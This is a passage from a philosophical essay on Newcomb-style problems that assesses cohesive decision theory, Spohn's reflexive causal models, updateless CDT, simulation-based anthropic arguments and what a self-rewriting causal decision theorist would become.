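Meacham admits another drawback, which affects both the causal and evidential versions. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably give in and drink if she goes. An evening at home is worth 0 to her, a sober evening at the bar 2, and a drunken one −10. If she has probability p of drinking there, going to the bar has an expected value of 2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p. She should therefore stay at home, by ordinary reckoning, whenever p is greater than 1/6.

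Under cohesive decision theory, she should go to the bar. The theory ranks each strategy on the supposition that she follows *all* of it, and the best strategy is to go and not drink. Her expectation that she will drink once she is there doesn't affect the ranking.

She has to plan around her own weakness when she decides what to do this evening, even if, as a defender could say, the theory gives her good advice at both stages and she has only herself to blame if she ignores it at the bar. The theory requires no willpower in the sense that its verdicts don't depend on how much a person has, so it can give weak people advice that is safe only for strong ones. A resolute chooser at least has to be able to carry out her plan before it can give her reasons to act.

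### Why obey beliefs I no longer hold?

Several people complained to Meacham that an agent should choose what seems reasonable by her current beliefs, not by beliefs she had before she knew anything. He replies that this complaint is hard to state in a compelling way. If "reasonable" means whatever maximises ordinary expected utility, the complaint assumes that the standard theory is correct. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory *is* doing what is reasonable by her current beliefs. If the critic is asking why anyone should accept the theory, Meacham answers that we have reason to accept it to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct.

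This reply does show that the theory isn't incoherent. But critics can restate the complaint without defining "reasonable" at all. The agent's initial beliefs gave weight to possibilities that she now knows are not actual, and it seems odd to make sacrifices for the sake of those possibilities. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, remarks that Meacham says little about why initial beliefs should govern, and discusses a case that brings out the difficulty. (Nesov devised it under the name Counterfactual Mugging.)

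A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he will give an agent $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 had it landed tails. If it lands tails, he will ask her for the $5. It lands tails, and he explains all this and asks for the money. Before the toss, assuming a perfect predictor, a strategy of paying was worth ½ × (−$5) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,997.50, and a strategy of refusing was worth nothing. So if her initial beliefs gave heads and tails equal chances, she should pay according to the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, even though she knows that the coin landed tails and that nobody will ever give her the million. The same holds for any price below $1,000,000, even $900,000, because the strategy of paying still has a positive value.

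Under the theory, she should refuse to pay if the psychologist cheated by tossing the coin until he got tails and then asking for $5, because a strategy of paying would have no chance of winning anything. The recommendation to pay is troubling when he tosses honestly. Barnett's own theory, which also ranks policies instead of acts, makes the same recommendation. Barnett concedes that there is no compelling argument for paying in this particular case, but accepts the result and defends it by pointing to the hitchhiker, who gets his lift only if he will later set aside the fact that he is already safe.

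But the hitchhiker who pays is alive because he is someone who pays, whereas the person who hands over $5 after tails has gained nothing from her willingness to do so and would have been better off without it. Under Gauthier's revised test, the hitchhiker should pay and the other person should refuse. Sympathy for the hitchhiker therefore gives only limited support to a theory that treats them alike. Since Meacham rests the case for cohesive decision theory on its intuitive verdicts, we must also weigh its verdicts on these cases, along with those on the visible $1,000 and the evening at the bar. His reply gives someone whose intuitions favour two-boxing little reason to change her mind.

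### Before or after the prediction?

Greene's objection concerns the causal version, and he raises it on behalf of one-boxing. On Monday the agent knows that the predictor has already acted, but her ur-priors contain no evidence, including evidence of what day it is. In Greene's example, the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent choosing a strategy without any evidence must consider whether she is located before or after that moment, because a one-boxing strategy can influence the forecast only if she is before it.

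Let q be the probability, by her ur-priors, that she is located before the forecast, and suppose that the predictor is perfect.

- If she is before the forecast, the one-boxing strategy brings her $1,000,000 and the two-boxing strategy $1,000. One-boxing is better by $999,000.
- If she is after the forecast, the contents are fixed and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore the better strategy to bind herself to when q × $999,000 is greater than (1 − q) × $1,000. Adding q × $1,000 to both sides gives q × $1,000,000 > $1,000, so q must exceed 0.001.

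The general rule for a perfect predictor is that q must exceed the sum she leaves behind divided by the prize. With a prize of $1,000,000, the threshold rises quickly as the smaller sum grows:

| Sum she would have to leave behind | One-boxing is the better strategy if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 10% |
| $500,000 | 50% |
| $900,000 | 90% |

Reducing the prize has the same effect. An imperfect predictor raises the threshold too, though at 99% accuracy only from 0.001 to about 0.00102.

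Whether q meets the threshold of 0.001 depends on the date of the forecast. Suppose she could be located on any day in a span of a hundred years, and her ur-priors treat the days as equally likely. If the predictor makes its forecast in the first 36 days, q is below 0.001 and she should take both boxes. If it makes the forecast after a year, q is about 0.01, and she should leave $1,000 behind, but not $20,000. Greene finds it arbitrary that her choice should depend on such details. He also points out that when the theory tells its followers to take both boxes, they do as badly as followers of CDT, which the theory was supposed to prevent. The calculation also assumes that ur-priors about one's location in time have definite values. Greene doubts that they do, because it is hard to say how confident someone with no evidence should be that today is before July 2017.

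The objection seems right about the reading of "initial" that Meacham prefers. It is much weaker if the initial beliefs belong to someone who knows that she is at the start of her life. Any later forecast is then still in her future, so the causal version recommends one-boxing unless the predictor acted before she was born. The objection doesn't affect the evidential version at all, because following a one-boxing strategy is evidence of a full box whether the forecast is past or future. But the evidential version brings back the problem of Susan's smoking.

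Greene thinks Meacham's cohesive decision theory is wrong to take away the agent's information, because what hurts her in Newcomb's problem is her position in time. In his 2013 dissertation, Greene instead proposed "inceptive maximization", under which she should follow the plan that would have maximised expected utility at the beginning. By this he meant preferably the beginning of everything, because a forecast made shortly before someone's birth seemed to him no different in principle from one made shortly after. By 2018, however, he held that a forecast from before her birth tests whatever produced her, not her way of making decisions.

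He has a good reason for going back as far as possible. Suppose that before the original psychologist made his forecast, another psychologist awarded the agent $1,000,000,000 if she expected the agent to *accept* the $1,000. The original psychologist pays $1,000,000 if he expects the agent to refuse it, and each forecast is 90% reliable. Between the two forecasts, refusing is the better plan, worth $900,000 against $101,000 for accepting. Before both forecasts, which is the only standpoint that takes both into account, accepting is worth about $900 million and refusing about $101 million.

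Inceptive maximization still faces a version of the question about old beliefs. Greene lets the agent use some of what she has learned since the beginning. For example, if she discovers that the predictor was guessing, she may take the $1,000. But if the boxes are transparent, she mustn't use the fact that she can see the million, because then she would take both. So the theory needs a principled way to decide which discoveries count, and moving the standpoint back in time doesn't provide one.

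### From one agent to many

Meacham suggests that we can think of cohesive decision theory as a way of coordinating what one person does at different times, and he sketches an extension that would coordinate different people. A *global* comprehensive strategy pairs every possible agent with a comprehensive strategy. Its value is

GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) · Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

This has the same form as the second formula above, but each oupᵢ is now a hypothesis about the objective ur-prior, the one set of beliefs that anybody without evidence ought to have. With an objective ur-prior, we don't need to choose whose initial beliefs should count. The agent finds the best global strategy and does her part in it.

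As it stands, this rule doesn't make people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The utilities u are those of the person deciding. If she cares only about her own payoff, the global strategy she ranks highest is one in which the other player cooperates and she refuses, so she does her part by refusing. The other player reasons the same way, and both get the poor result they would have got without the rule.

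The rule is more promising for people who want the same thing. Infinitely many advisers each decide on one piece of Eve's apple, and they care only about her, so they all favor global strategies in which only finitely many of them accept. But, as with Eve's own binding acts, no such strategy is best, and the theory permits any that is good enough. If every adviser picked one of these strategies that included his own piece, all of them would accept, and Eve would still be expelled from the Garden.

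## Can causal decision theory recommend one box if its model of the choice is enlarged?

Fisher and Meacham reach one-boxing by having the agent evaluate dispositions or strategies instead of acts. A smaller change might be enough, in which she still compares her options by their effects, as CDT requires, but uses a fuller model of her situation. The usual model treats her act as uncaused. A fuller one might include the decision behind the act, the rule she decides by, or the possibility that she is herself part of the predictor's calculation.

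### Spohn's reflexive models

Wolfgang Spohn developed his own version of CDT in 1976 and remained a committed two-boxer for decades, until the standard reply to "why ain'cha rich?" began to sound self-pitying to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

Spohn begins with the ordinary model of Newcomb's problem, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's act and the prediction each have an arrow to her payoff. No arrow connects the act with the prediction, and none leads into the act. In his version of CDT, a deliberating agent treats her act as hers to choose, so she ignores its causes and assigns no probability to it. Anything the act doesn't influence is then probabilistically independent of it. The predictor's record of accuracy therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and two-boxing is better by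 $1,000.

A *reflexive* model adds the agent's decision situation, by which Spohn means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act. The decision situation causes the act and can have other effects too. In the toxin puzzle, for example, if someone decides before midnight to drink, her decision causes the detector to register her intention and also causes her to drink the next day, without reconsidering. This is the better decision because the reward far outweighs the illness. If she leaves the decision until she is standing in front of the glass, it can no longer affect the detector, and she should decide not to drink.

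Ellery Eells had already given a reflexive model of Newcomb's problem in 1982. In his model, some unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the agent's decision situation, which causes her act. An agent who is aware of her decision situation learns nothing more about the earlier factor from her act, so the act is no evidence to her about what is in the opaque box. Eells concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn's suggestion, which he calls "shamefully simple", is that the decision situation itself is the common cause of the prediction and the act.

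| Model | What causes the prediction | What causes the act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not included | Not included | Both boxes |
| Eells's reflexive model | An unknown earlier factor | Her decision, which the same factor influences | Both boxes |
| Spohn's reflexive model | Her decision | Her decision | One box |

In Spohn's model, an agent's decision to take one box causes the predictor to forecast one-boxing and causes the agent to take one box. If the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy, deciding to take one box has an expected value of $990,000, and deciding to take both has an expected value of $11,000. The agent therefore decides on one box and takes it when the boxes are in front of her.

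Spohn then translates this result back into a model that contains only acts. If we delete the decision from the graph, its two effects, the act and the prediction, are still correlated, and he represents the correlation by an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow runs backwards in time, but it represents a "shadow" of the deleted common cause, not a causal influence of the act on the prediction. He draws it in this direction because CDT removes every arrow that leads into an act, so an arrow from the prediction to the act would disappear, along with the information about their common cause. With the arrow in place, the ordinary rule of maximising conditional expected utility favours one box.

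EDT gives the same figures, but Spohn denies that he has adopted it. He agrees with other causal theorists that someone like Susan, for whom smoking is only a symptom, should smoke. But if the *desire* to smoke caused cancer by some route that didn't involve smoking, he says, a rational person wouldn't have the desire and so wouldn't smoke. He counts smoking as relevant evidence only when its correlation with cancer comes from side effects of the decision itself.

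### When did she decide?

The argument requires the decision to come before the prediction, but in the usual story the agent first hears of the boxes on Monday, after the prediction. Spohn replies that someone who starts deliberating on Monday need not be deciding then. She may discover that she was already committed to one-boxing, just as people who have never wondered whether polar bears live in Africa already have a settled view. He suggests that a rational person is committed simply by being rational, and that the predictor observes this. He admits that this sounds strange and may be "the weak part" of his account.

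This seems to be a serious weakness. People may well have settled dispositions about questions they have never considered. But if the agent was committed long before she heard of the boxes, her commitment didn't come from CDT's comparison of the effects of each decision. And if the question is open for her on Monday, Spohn's graph doesn't describe her. She is like the person who is still undecided in front of the toxin, and Spohn agrees that this person should not drink.

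Eells's agent took both boxes because she knew her own decision situation. Spohn requires his agent to know hers as well, and in his graph, too, her act gives no evidence about the prediction once that knowledge is taken into account. He avoids Eells's conclusion by leaving the knowledge out of the model she uses to choose, because he holds that it doesn't affect which act is best. That is reasonable while her decision is still open, since she can't take as given what she is still deciding. By Monday, though, an early decision is a fact about the past. The argument therefore shows that it is best to *decide early* on one box, which two-boxers already accept, as they accept signing the lawyer's order.

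Spohn would deny that Monday brings a second choice. On his account, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so a person who expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided. He allows that an outside observer may see a woman sincerely intend to marry and, two weeks later, just as firmly intend not to. But if a sincere person can change her mind, so can an agent in front of the boxes, and a causal theorist will say that she gains $1,000 by doing so.

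So CDT recommends one-boxing to someone who decides before the forecast and can't reconsider, but that agent has in effect bound herself. For everyone else, the shadow arrow makes a correlation count on Monday even though the act has no influence on the prediction. CDT was designed to exclude such correlations.

Spohn's 2012 paper also left open how an agent should choose if she expects to face several decisions in turn. He said that nobody knew the right general rule, but that Newcomb's problem didn't require one because his model of it contains only one decision. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) proposes a rule for people who expect their decision situations to change. It argues that neither picking the best strategy in the ordinary way nor sophisticated choice responds adequately to foreseen changes in one's beliefs and preferences. A two-boxer could say that Newcomb's problem does need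 such a rule, because an agent who decides on Thursday can decide again on Monday.

### Coherence over time

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer what they call a friendly amendment to Spohn's account. They treat the decision as a process that begins by the time the predictor interviews the agent and ends when she takes the boxes. She may change her mind several times. But a rational person's beliefs, desires and choices fit together over time, so whatever process leads to her choice leaves signs of that choice that the predictor can read. Their argument doesn't depend on the predictor's exact accuracy, provided its success is no accident.

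They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect where the ball goes. A golfer with a sore shoulder might therefore decide to swing hard and stop once she has hit the ball. If she has hit it well, stopping won't hurt the shot, and if she has hit it badly, following through won't help. But she will play one bad shot after another, because nobody can perform the first half of a good swing separately from the second.

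The comparison with a golf swing explains why people who plan to two-box rarely find the million. A plan to stop short spoils the swing before the club reaches the ball, just as a plan to take both boxes affects what the predictor sees. A two-boxer can accept this and still say that if the ball is already in the air and the golfer can spare her shoulder by stopping short, she should. Viger and colleagues would reply that a last-minute change of mind also leaves signs. That would make the change of mind evidence that the box is empty, without giving us reason to think it caused the box to be empty.

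Viger and colleagues therefore also reject a claim that two-boxers rely on, that someone who took one box and won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both. They argue that if she had taken both, her earlier state of mind would have been different, the predictor would have noticed, and she would have won only $1,000. Philosophers call this kind of conditional "backtracking" because it reasons from a change in the present to a change in the past. Lewis's standard alternative keeps the past as it was and supposes that a tiny miracle changes the choice at the last moment. Viger and colleagues object that such a miracle would make a committed one-boxer act against her own psychological history, and therefore irrationally.

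But coherence alone doesn't favour taking one box. In the story that opens their paper, a philosophy student takes both boxes because her choice can't change what is already in them. Her choice fits her character and beliefs so well that the predictor foresaw it after asking her one question. It counts as a mistake only if we evaluate it with the backtracking conditional, and CDT excludes such conditionals by holding the contents of the box fixed.

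The amendment also weakens Spohn's defence. In Eells's model, the agent's self-awareness cancels the correlation, and Spohn made the decision itself the common cause to prevent this. Viger and colleagues trace the common cause back to the agent's earlier psychology or, if the predictor acted in the distant past, to a chain of events of which only the last part is her own thinking. This earlier cause looks very much like Eells's unknown factor, and Spohn accepts that two-boxing is rational in Eells's model.

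Viger and colleagues distinguish cases that two-boxers treat alike. Suppose the contestant falls ill after her interview and a friend, whom the predictor has never studied, plays in her place. They agree that the friend should take both boxes, since the friend's choice has no connection with the prediction. EDT can also draw this distinction, but CDT can't, and Viger and colleagues don't try to preserve CDT's verdict. They say that when behaviour is irrational according to CDT but richly rewarded, it is rational to behave that way.

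### Choosing a rule instead of an act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds the rule behind the agent's act to the model. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of an act is a decision rule, which assigns an act to each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to her act, and a path runs from her rule through the predictor's mechanism to the prediction.

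To evaluate an act in the usual causal way, we suppose that something sets the act from outside. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act has no connection with the prediction, and two-boxing is better. To evaluate a rule, we suppose that something sets the rule. This changes both the act and the prediction, and one-boxing is better. MacDermott and colleagues write the two calculations as

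E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs] and E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)].

Here U is utility, D is the act, D̃ is the rule, and "do" marks the variable we imagine setting from outside. The first calculation is ordinary CDT and takes account of what the agent observes (Obs). The second does not, and they call the theory that uses it updateless CDT.

When the box is opaque, the agent observes nothing relevant, so evaluating rules instead of acts is enough to favour one-boxing. The dollar figures are for the version with transparent boxes, where the predictor inserts the million only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing the money. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see, so with a 99% accurate predictor they can expect only $11,000.

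Suppose they could bind themselves in advance to take one box on seeing the million, while remaining free to take the $1,000 if the million was missing. They could then expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent who had no chance to bind herself can expect the same $990,010 if she acts as she would have bound herself to act. To do this, she must both evaluate rules instead of acts and set aside what she sees, and each of these is a change to CDT. The table shows how she would compare one-boxing with two-boxing when she can see the million.

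| | She takes account of seeing the million | She sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| She evaluates acts | One box $1,000,000, both $1,001,000 | Both boxes are better by $1,000, whatever the chance of the million |
| She evaluates rules | One box $1,000,000, both $1,001,000 | One box $990,010, both $11,000 |

If she evaluates rules but takes account of the million she sees, she gets the million under every rule, so the best rule is the one under which she also takes the $1,000. If she sets aside what she sees but evaluates acts, taking the $1,000 is still better because her act can't influence the forecast. She has a reason to leave the $1,000 only if she both evaluates rules and sets aside what she sees.

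Viger and colleagues argue that the transparent version of the game, in which the contestant looks before choosing, is inconsistent with a reliable predictor. Their reason is that contrary agents, whom Meacham excludes, would do the opposite of whatever they see predicted. In a graph, the inconsistency appears as a loop, because the prediction depends on the act and the act depends on the prediction the contestant sees. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making predictions depend on the agent's rule, so the transparent version remains a legitimate test.

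Updateless CDT keeps CDT's causal method. We could even measure a rule's value by experiment, by assigning rules to people at random and recording how much they win. But we would have to assign the rules before the predictor studied anyone, because a rule adopted on Monday can't affect a forecast made the previous Friday. Updateless CDT therefore recommends one-boxing to an unwarned agent by evaluating her rule as if the forecast had not yet been made, much as Fisher's theory does with dispositions. The graph makes this step explicit but doesn't give a two-boxer a new reason to accept it. MacDermott and colleagues classify updateless CDT as a different theory from CDT, which seems right.

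Updateless CDT also doesn't secure cooperation in every similar case. If two agents with the same computer code play a prisoner's dilemma, each defects under updateless CDT, because physically changing one agent's rule wouldn't change the other's. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs, so she cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues caution that nobody can yet say how an agent could discover the effects of such a "logical" intervention, even in principle.

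Spohn's proposal has been described as somewhat similar to a variant of FDT that takes account of observations. That variant recommends taking only the opaque box in the original problem, but taking both boxes when both are transparent. If the comparison holds, Spohn's argument wouldn't justify taking one box for someone who can see the million, even if it does in the original problem.

### Might the agent be the predictor's simulation?

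Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running an exact simulation of the agent, who sees what look like ordinary boxes. She then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, among others, have suggested that this gives her a causal reason to take one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, illustrate the argument with an agent who thinks each possibility equally likely:

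- If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so it is better than taking both by $1,000,000.
- If she is the real person, taking one box loses her $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. It is better whenever her chance of being the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001. The calculation assumes that the simulation cares about how much money the real person receives.

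This argument works for an agent who has had no warning. It also works with transparent boxes if the predictor simulates her response to a full box, because someone who sees the million may be in that simulation. She influences either the prediction or the real payout, but not both, whereas the single decision of Spohn's agent causes both the prediction and the act.

In this case, CDT recommends one-boxing without any change to the theory. But a two-boxer can agree and still take both boxes in the standard problem. Here the agent's choice might cause the million to be there, whereas in the standard problem the two-boxer is certain that the contents are already settled.

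Not every predictor needs to simulate the agent every time. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. His forecasts are then 75% accurate. How likely she is to be the simulation depends on a dispute about how to assign probabilities when there may be several copies of oneself:

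- She might give heads and tails equal chances and then divide the chance of tails equally between the simulation and the real person. Her chance of being the simulation is then 1/4, and one-boxing is better by $249,250.
- Under "thirding", she counts how many copies of her to expect in each position. Her chance of being the simulation is then 1/3, and one-boxing is better by about $332,667.

### When the best policy can be recovered

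Cooper and colleagues ask whether, in Newcomb-like problems generally, a similar change in the agent's beliefs about who and where she is could reconcile CDT with the policy that is best in advance. A policy here gives a probability to each act, so it may involve randomising. They call a policy ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it and evaluates acts by CDT finds none better than those it prescribes.

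Their results depend on how the predictor, or anyone else whose behaviour is linked to the agent's, responds to her policy:

- Some responses could come from running a fixed number of independent simulations of her and applying a rule to the results. The policies that are best in advance are then always ratifiable, if she uses thirding to work out how likely she is to be each simulation.
- If the response is differentiable, meaning roughly that it varies smoothly with her policy, the best policies are also ratifiable. Her beliefs about who she might be then have to depend on the policy she expects to follow.
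- If the response is continuous but not smooth, simulations can approximate it as closely as we like. Some sequence of ratifiable policies in the approximations then approaches the best policies in the original problem.

In the first two cases, a policy is ratifiable exactly when its expected value, calculated in advance, has no upward slope toward any act. In the standard problem, the expected value rises steadily with the probability of one-boxing, so only one-boxing is ratifiable. In other problems, a poor policy can also be ratifiable.

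One of their examples shows this. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that stops her remembering her first choice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. She would behave this way if she simulated Dorothea three times and then followed the majority with probability 5/6.

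We can therefore model the case with six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. Three policies are ratifiable. The values in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 (the lowest possible) |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 (the highest possible) |

CDT combined with these beliefs thus permits both the best policy and the worst one. Expected value is lowest at p = 0.36, where a very small change in p makes almost no difference to it, so an agent who expects to follow that policy finds neither act better than the other.

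The results also assume that once everyone's policy is given, people randomise independently each time they act, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. The results further require that the response not jump, as it would if, for instance, a predictor filled the box for people who are certain to take one box but not for people with even the slightest chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, no reasonable set of beliefs makes the best policy ratifiable. Beliefs are reasonable here if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, thinks that her choice influences what such a copy does, and gives no probability to being in a situation that can't arise.

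For the method to apply generally, the agent must sometimes believe that she might be the prediction even when the predictor runs no simulation. Cooper and colleagues defend this by suggesting that whether she should identify with something may depend only on its behaviour. But this has odd consequences when, for example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora wear shoes of different colours. Dorothea can look down and see which twin she is, yet CDT may miss the best policy unless she gives some probability to being Theodora. Her beliefs would then reflect the correlation between the twins' choices more than what she can see.

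Cooper and colleagues' standard of success is also evidential, because they evaluate a policy in advance by conditioning on it, as EDT does. Their method would count one-boxing as best even if the predictor relied on the agent's genes, in which case CDT would give her no reason to commit to one-boxing at any time in her life. A two-boxer who is certain that nobody has simulated her could therefore object that her beliefs about who she is bring back the correlation that CDT excludes from her evaluation of acts.

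## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

A defender of CDT might hope that the theory needs no amendment. CDT already favours committing oneself in advance when this would lead to better outcomes, so an agent who follows it and can rewrite her own way of deciding might repair its faults herself. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider whether programmers need to worry about decision theory if an artificially intelligent system would correct its own mistakes.

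They answer that a system following CDT would correct only some of them. People can change how they decide only slowly and in part, but a program could do it by editing its own code, so much of the discussion imagines artificial agents. Writers often call the procedure a CDT follower would install "son of CDT", or CDT's successor.

### Working out the best rewrite

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes an agent who follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem soon. She wants only money and doesn't care about preserving her present way of thinking. She can leave her decision procedure as it is, or she can add an exception so that she takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and follows CDT everywhere else. If she adds the exception before the predictor studies her, she causes the box to be full and gets $1,000,000. If she leaves her procedure alone, she gets $1,000.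 By the standard of CDT, she should therefore add the exception.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that she would settle on this particular rewrite, since she might prefer some third procedure. There is in fact a better one, and we can find it from the way CDT evaluates any act. Rewriting is itself an act, so she judges it by its effects from that moment on. It affects whatever depends on what she is like afterwards, but nothing that depends only on what she was like before. She may therefore face two kinds of Newcomb problem:

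- The predictor relies on information about her from after the rewrite. A procedure that one-boxes then causes the million to be there, so it earns her $1,000,000, while one that two-boxes earns her $1,000.
- The predictor relies on information from before the rewrite. The contents of the box are then the same whichever procedure she installs, and one that two-boxes earns her $1,000 more.

The best procedure takes one box in problems of the first kind and both boxes in problems of the second. Yudkowsky's simple exception would cost her $1,000 every time she faced a problem of the second kind.

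The successor's choice depends on when the predictor got its information, not on when it fills the box. If a predictor fills the box next month using notes it made before the rewrite, the successor takes both boxes. If the agent doesn't know how old the information is, she can weigh the possibilities as Greene does for an agent who is unsure where she is in time. With a perfect predictor, the successor should take one box if the chance that the information dates from after the rewrite is more than one in a thousand.

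Soares and Fallenstein state the general rule that an agent who follows CDT and rewrites herself at time t will, from then on, do whatever would have been best according to effects calculated from t. In the discussion below the post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares (2014) adds that she would curse her fate in problems that had begun before t, but would still do badly in them.

The successor is no longer CDT. An agent who follows it leaves behind $1,000 that a follower of CDT would take, since taking the money would do no harm. The successor resembles McClennen's resolute choice, except that the agent always judges her plans from the moment of the rewrite. But a single rewrite can cover problems she has never thought of, so she could take one box even if she first hears about the predictor on the day of the choice, as long as the predictor studied her after the rewrite.

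### Two predictors and a rewrite on Tuesday

Suppose two perfect predictors each prepare a pair of boxes, with the usual payoffs, for the same agent. One examines her on Monday and the other on Wednesday. On Friday she chooses from both pairs. She has followed CDT all her life, but on Tuesday she gets one chance to rewrite her decision procedure.

If she changes nothing, she takes both boxes from each pair. Both predictors foresee this, so she gets $1,000 twice. If she installs the successor, she takes one box from Wednesday's pair and gets $1,000,000, but she still takes both from Monday's pair. The Monday predictor is perfect, so it foresaw the rewrite and her later choices, and it left its opaque box empty. Someone who has always one-boxed finds both opaque boxes full.

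| | Monday's pair | Wednesday's pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT who changes nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Follower of CDT who rewrites herself on Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Lifelong one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

She doesn't use Tuesday's opportunity to become a one-boxer in both games because, by her causal reasoning, one-boxing with Monday's pair would only lose her the visible $1,000, however likely she thinks it is that the opaque box there is full. Yet if she had been an agent who would choose on Tuesday to one-box in both games, the Monday predictor would have foreseen that too, and she would have received $2,000,000. One comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) makes the same point about two causal theorists who talk themselves into a better decision theory. They would still two-box if the predictor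 had acted before their conversation, even if it could foresee how the conversation would end.

The result depends on the date of the rewrite. If she rewrote herself on Sunday, she would make herself one-box in both games and get $2,000,000. By Thursday it would be too late to affect either prediction, and she would get $2,000. On Sunday she should pay up to $999,000 to rewrite herself at once instead of waiting until Tuesday. But if someone offered her on Tuesday the procedure she would have chosen on Sunday, she should pay up to $1,000 to have the one she would choose on Tuesday instead.

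CDT therefore has a different successor for each moment at which an agent might rewrite herself. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a program that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse, while a player who refuses alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Events happen in this order:

1. The program has a chance to rewrite itself.
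2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play each other.

At the first step, it should make itself cooperate with its copy. Both copies will inherit the change, so it can expect 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't do this, then at the third step each copy treats the other's behaviour as something it can't influence, so the usual dominance argument applies. Neither makes itself cooperate, and each gets 1.

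The program has the same goal at the first and third steps, but it counts a different set of events as open to its influence. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as a drift in CDT's aims, and point out that CDT recommends paying to prevent any *further* drift.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of the agent as gradually losing part of her values, because she stops caring about anything outside her future. Rewriting herself stops the loss but doesn't restore what has already gone. This describes her behavior well, since by Tuesday she won't give up a dollar for the sake of Monday's box. But a causal theorist can reasonably deny that it describes what the agent wants. She may still hope very much that Monday's box is full, while thinking that she can no longer do anything about it.

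The limitation is less serious the earlier the agent can act. A reader of Soares's post argued in defence of CDT that an agent who can rewrite itself immediately does as well as possible wherever others can read its mind but not its initial state. This defence is substantial, because a follower of CDT who had made herself a general one-boxer at twenty would leave the $1,000 behind in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even without warning of the particular predictor. But at twenty she would have needed to think of such predictors, consider them likely enough to prepare for, and be able to change herself reliably. If she did none of this, it doesn't help her on Monday that she could have. And even the earliest possible rewrite comes too late for some predictions.

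### Predictions made before the agent existed

Meacham describes a predictor that acts before the agent is born. In Carlsmith's version, the predictor was your great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the two boxes in the attic for you. EDT still favours taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both. Carlsmith favours one-boxing, but admits that he feels more inclined to take both boxes when he imagines climbing the stairs to the attic and seeing the thousand dollars through the glass.

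An even more extreme example is a predictor that recorded the state of the whole universe a billion years ago and calculated from it what the agent would do today. Yudkowsky credits this example to Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence. In all these cases, the agent can rewrite herself only after the prediction has been made. A follower of CDT will therefore take both boxes however early she acts, and so will every successor she might install.

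Yudkowsky used the example against Fisher's theory, which ranks dispositions by their effects from the critical point on. The critical point is the last natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions, and the theory recommends one-boxing only because this point normally comes before the prediction. If the predictor took its snapshot a billion years ago, the critical point came after it, and from then on the disposition to two-box earns $1,000 more. The theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, even though people who take one can still expect to be much richer.

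Yudkowsky traces the problem to Fisher's base theory, which is causal. If the base theory already recommended one-boxing in such cases, Fisher would get the answer he wants, but ranking dispositions would add nothing. This is a difficulty for defenders of Fisher who think one-boxing is right *whenever* the predictor is reliable. They might reply in two ways.

One reply is that the critical point can be moved back to before the agent existed. She had no dispositions then, but whoever or whatever made her may have tended to make agents of a certain kind. This works fairly well if the prediction came shortly before she came into existence. Her parents may already have been planning how to bring her up or, if she is a program, her designers may have been deciding how she would choose. It is only a small stretch to call either of these a natural opportunity for shaping dispositions.

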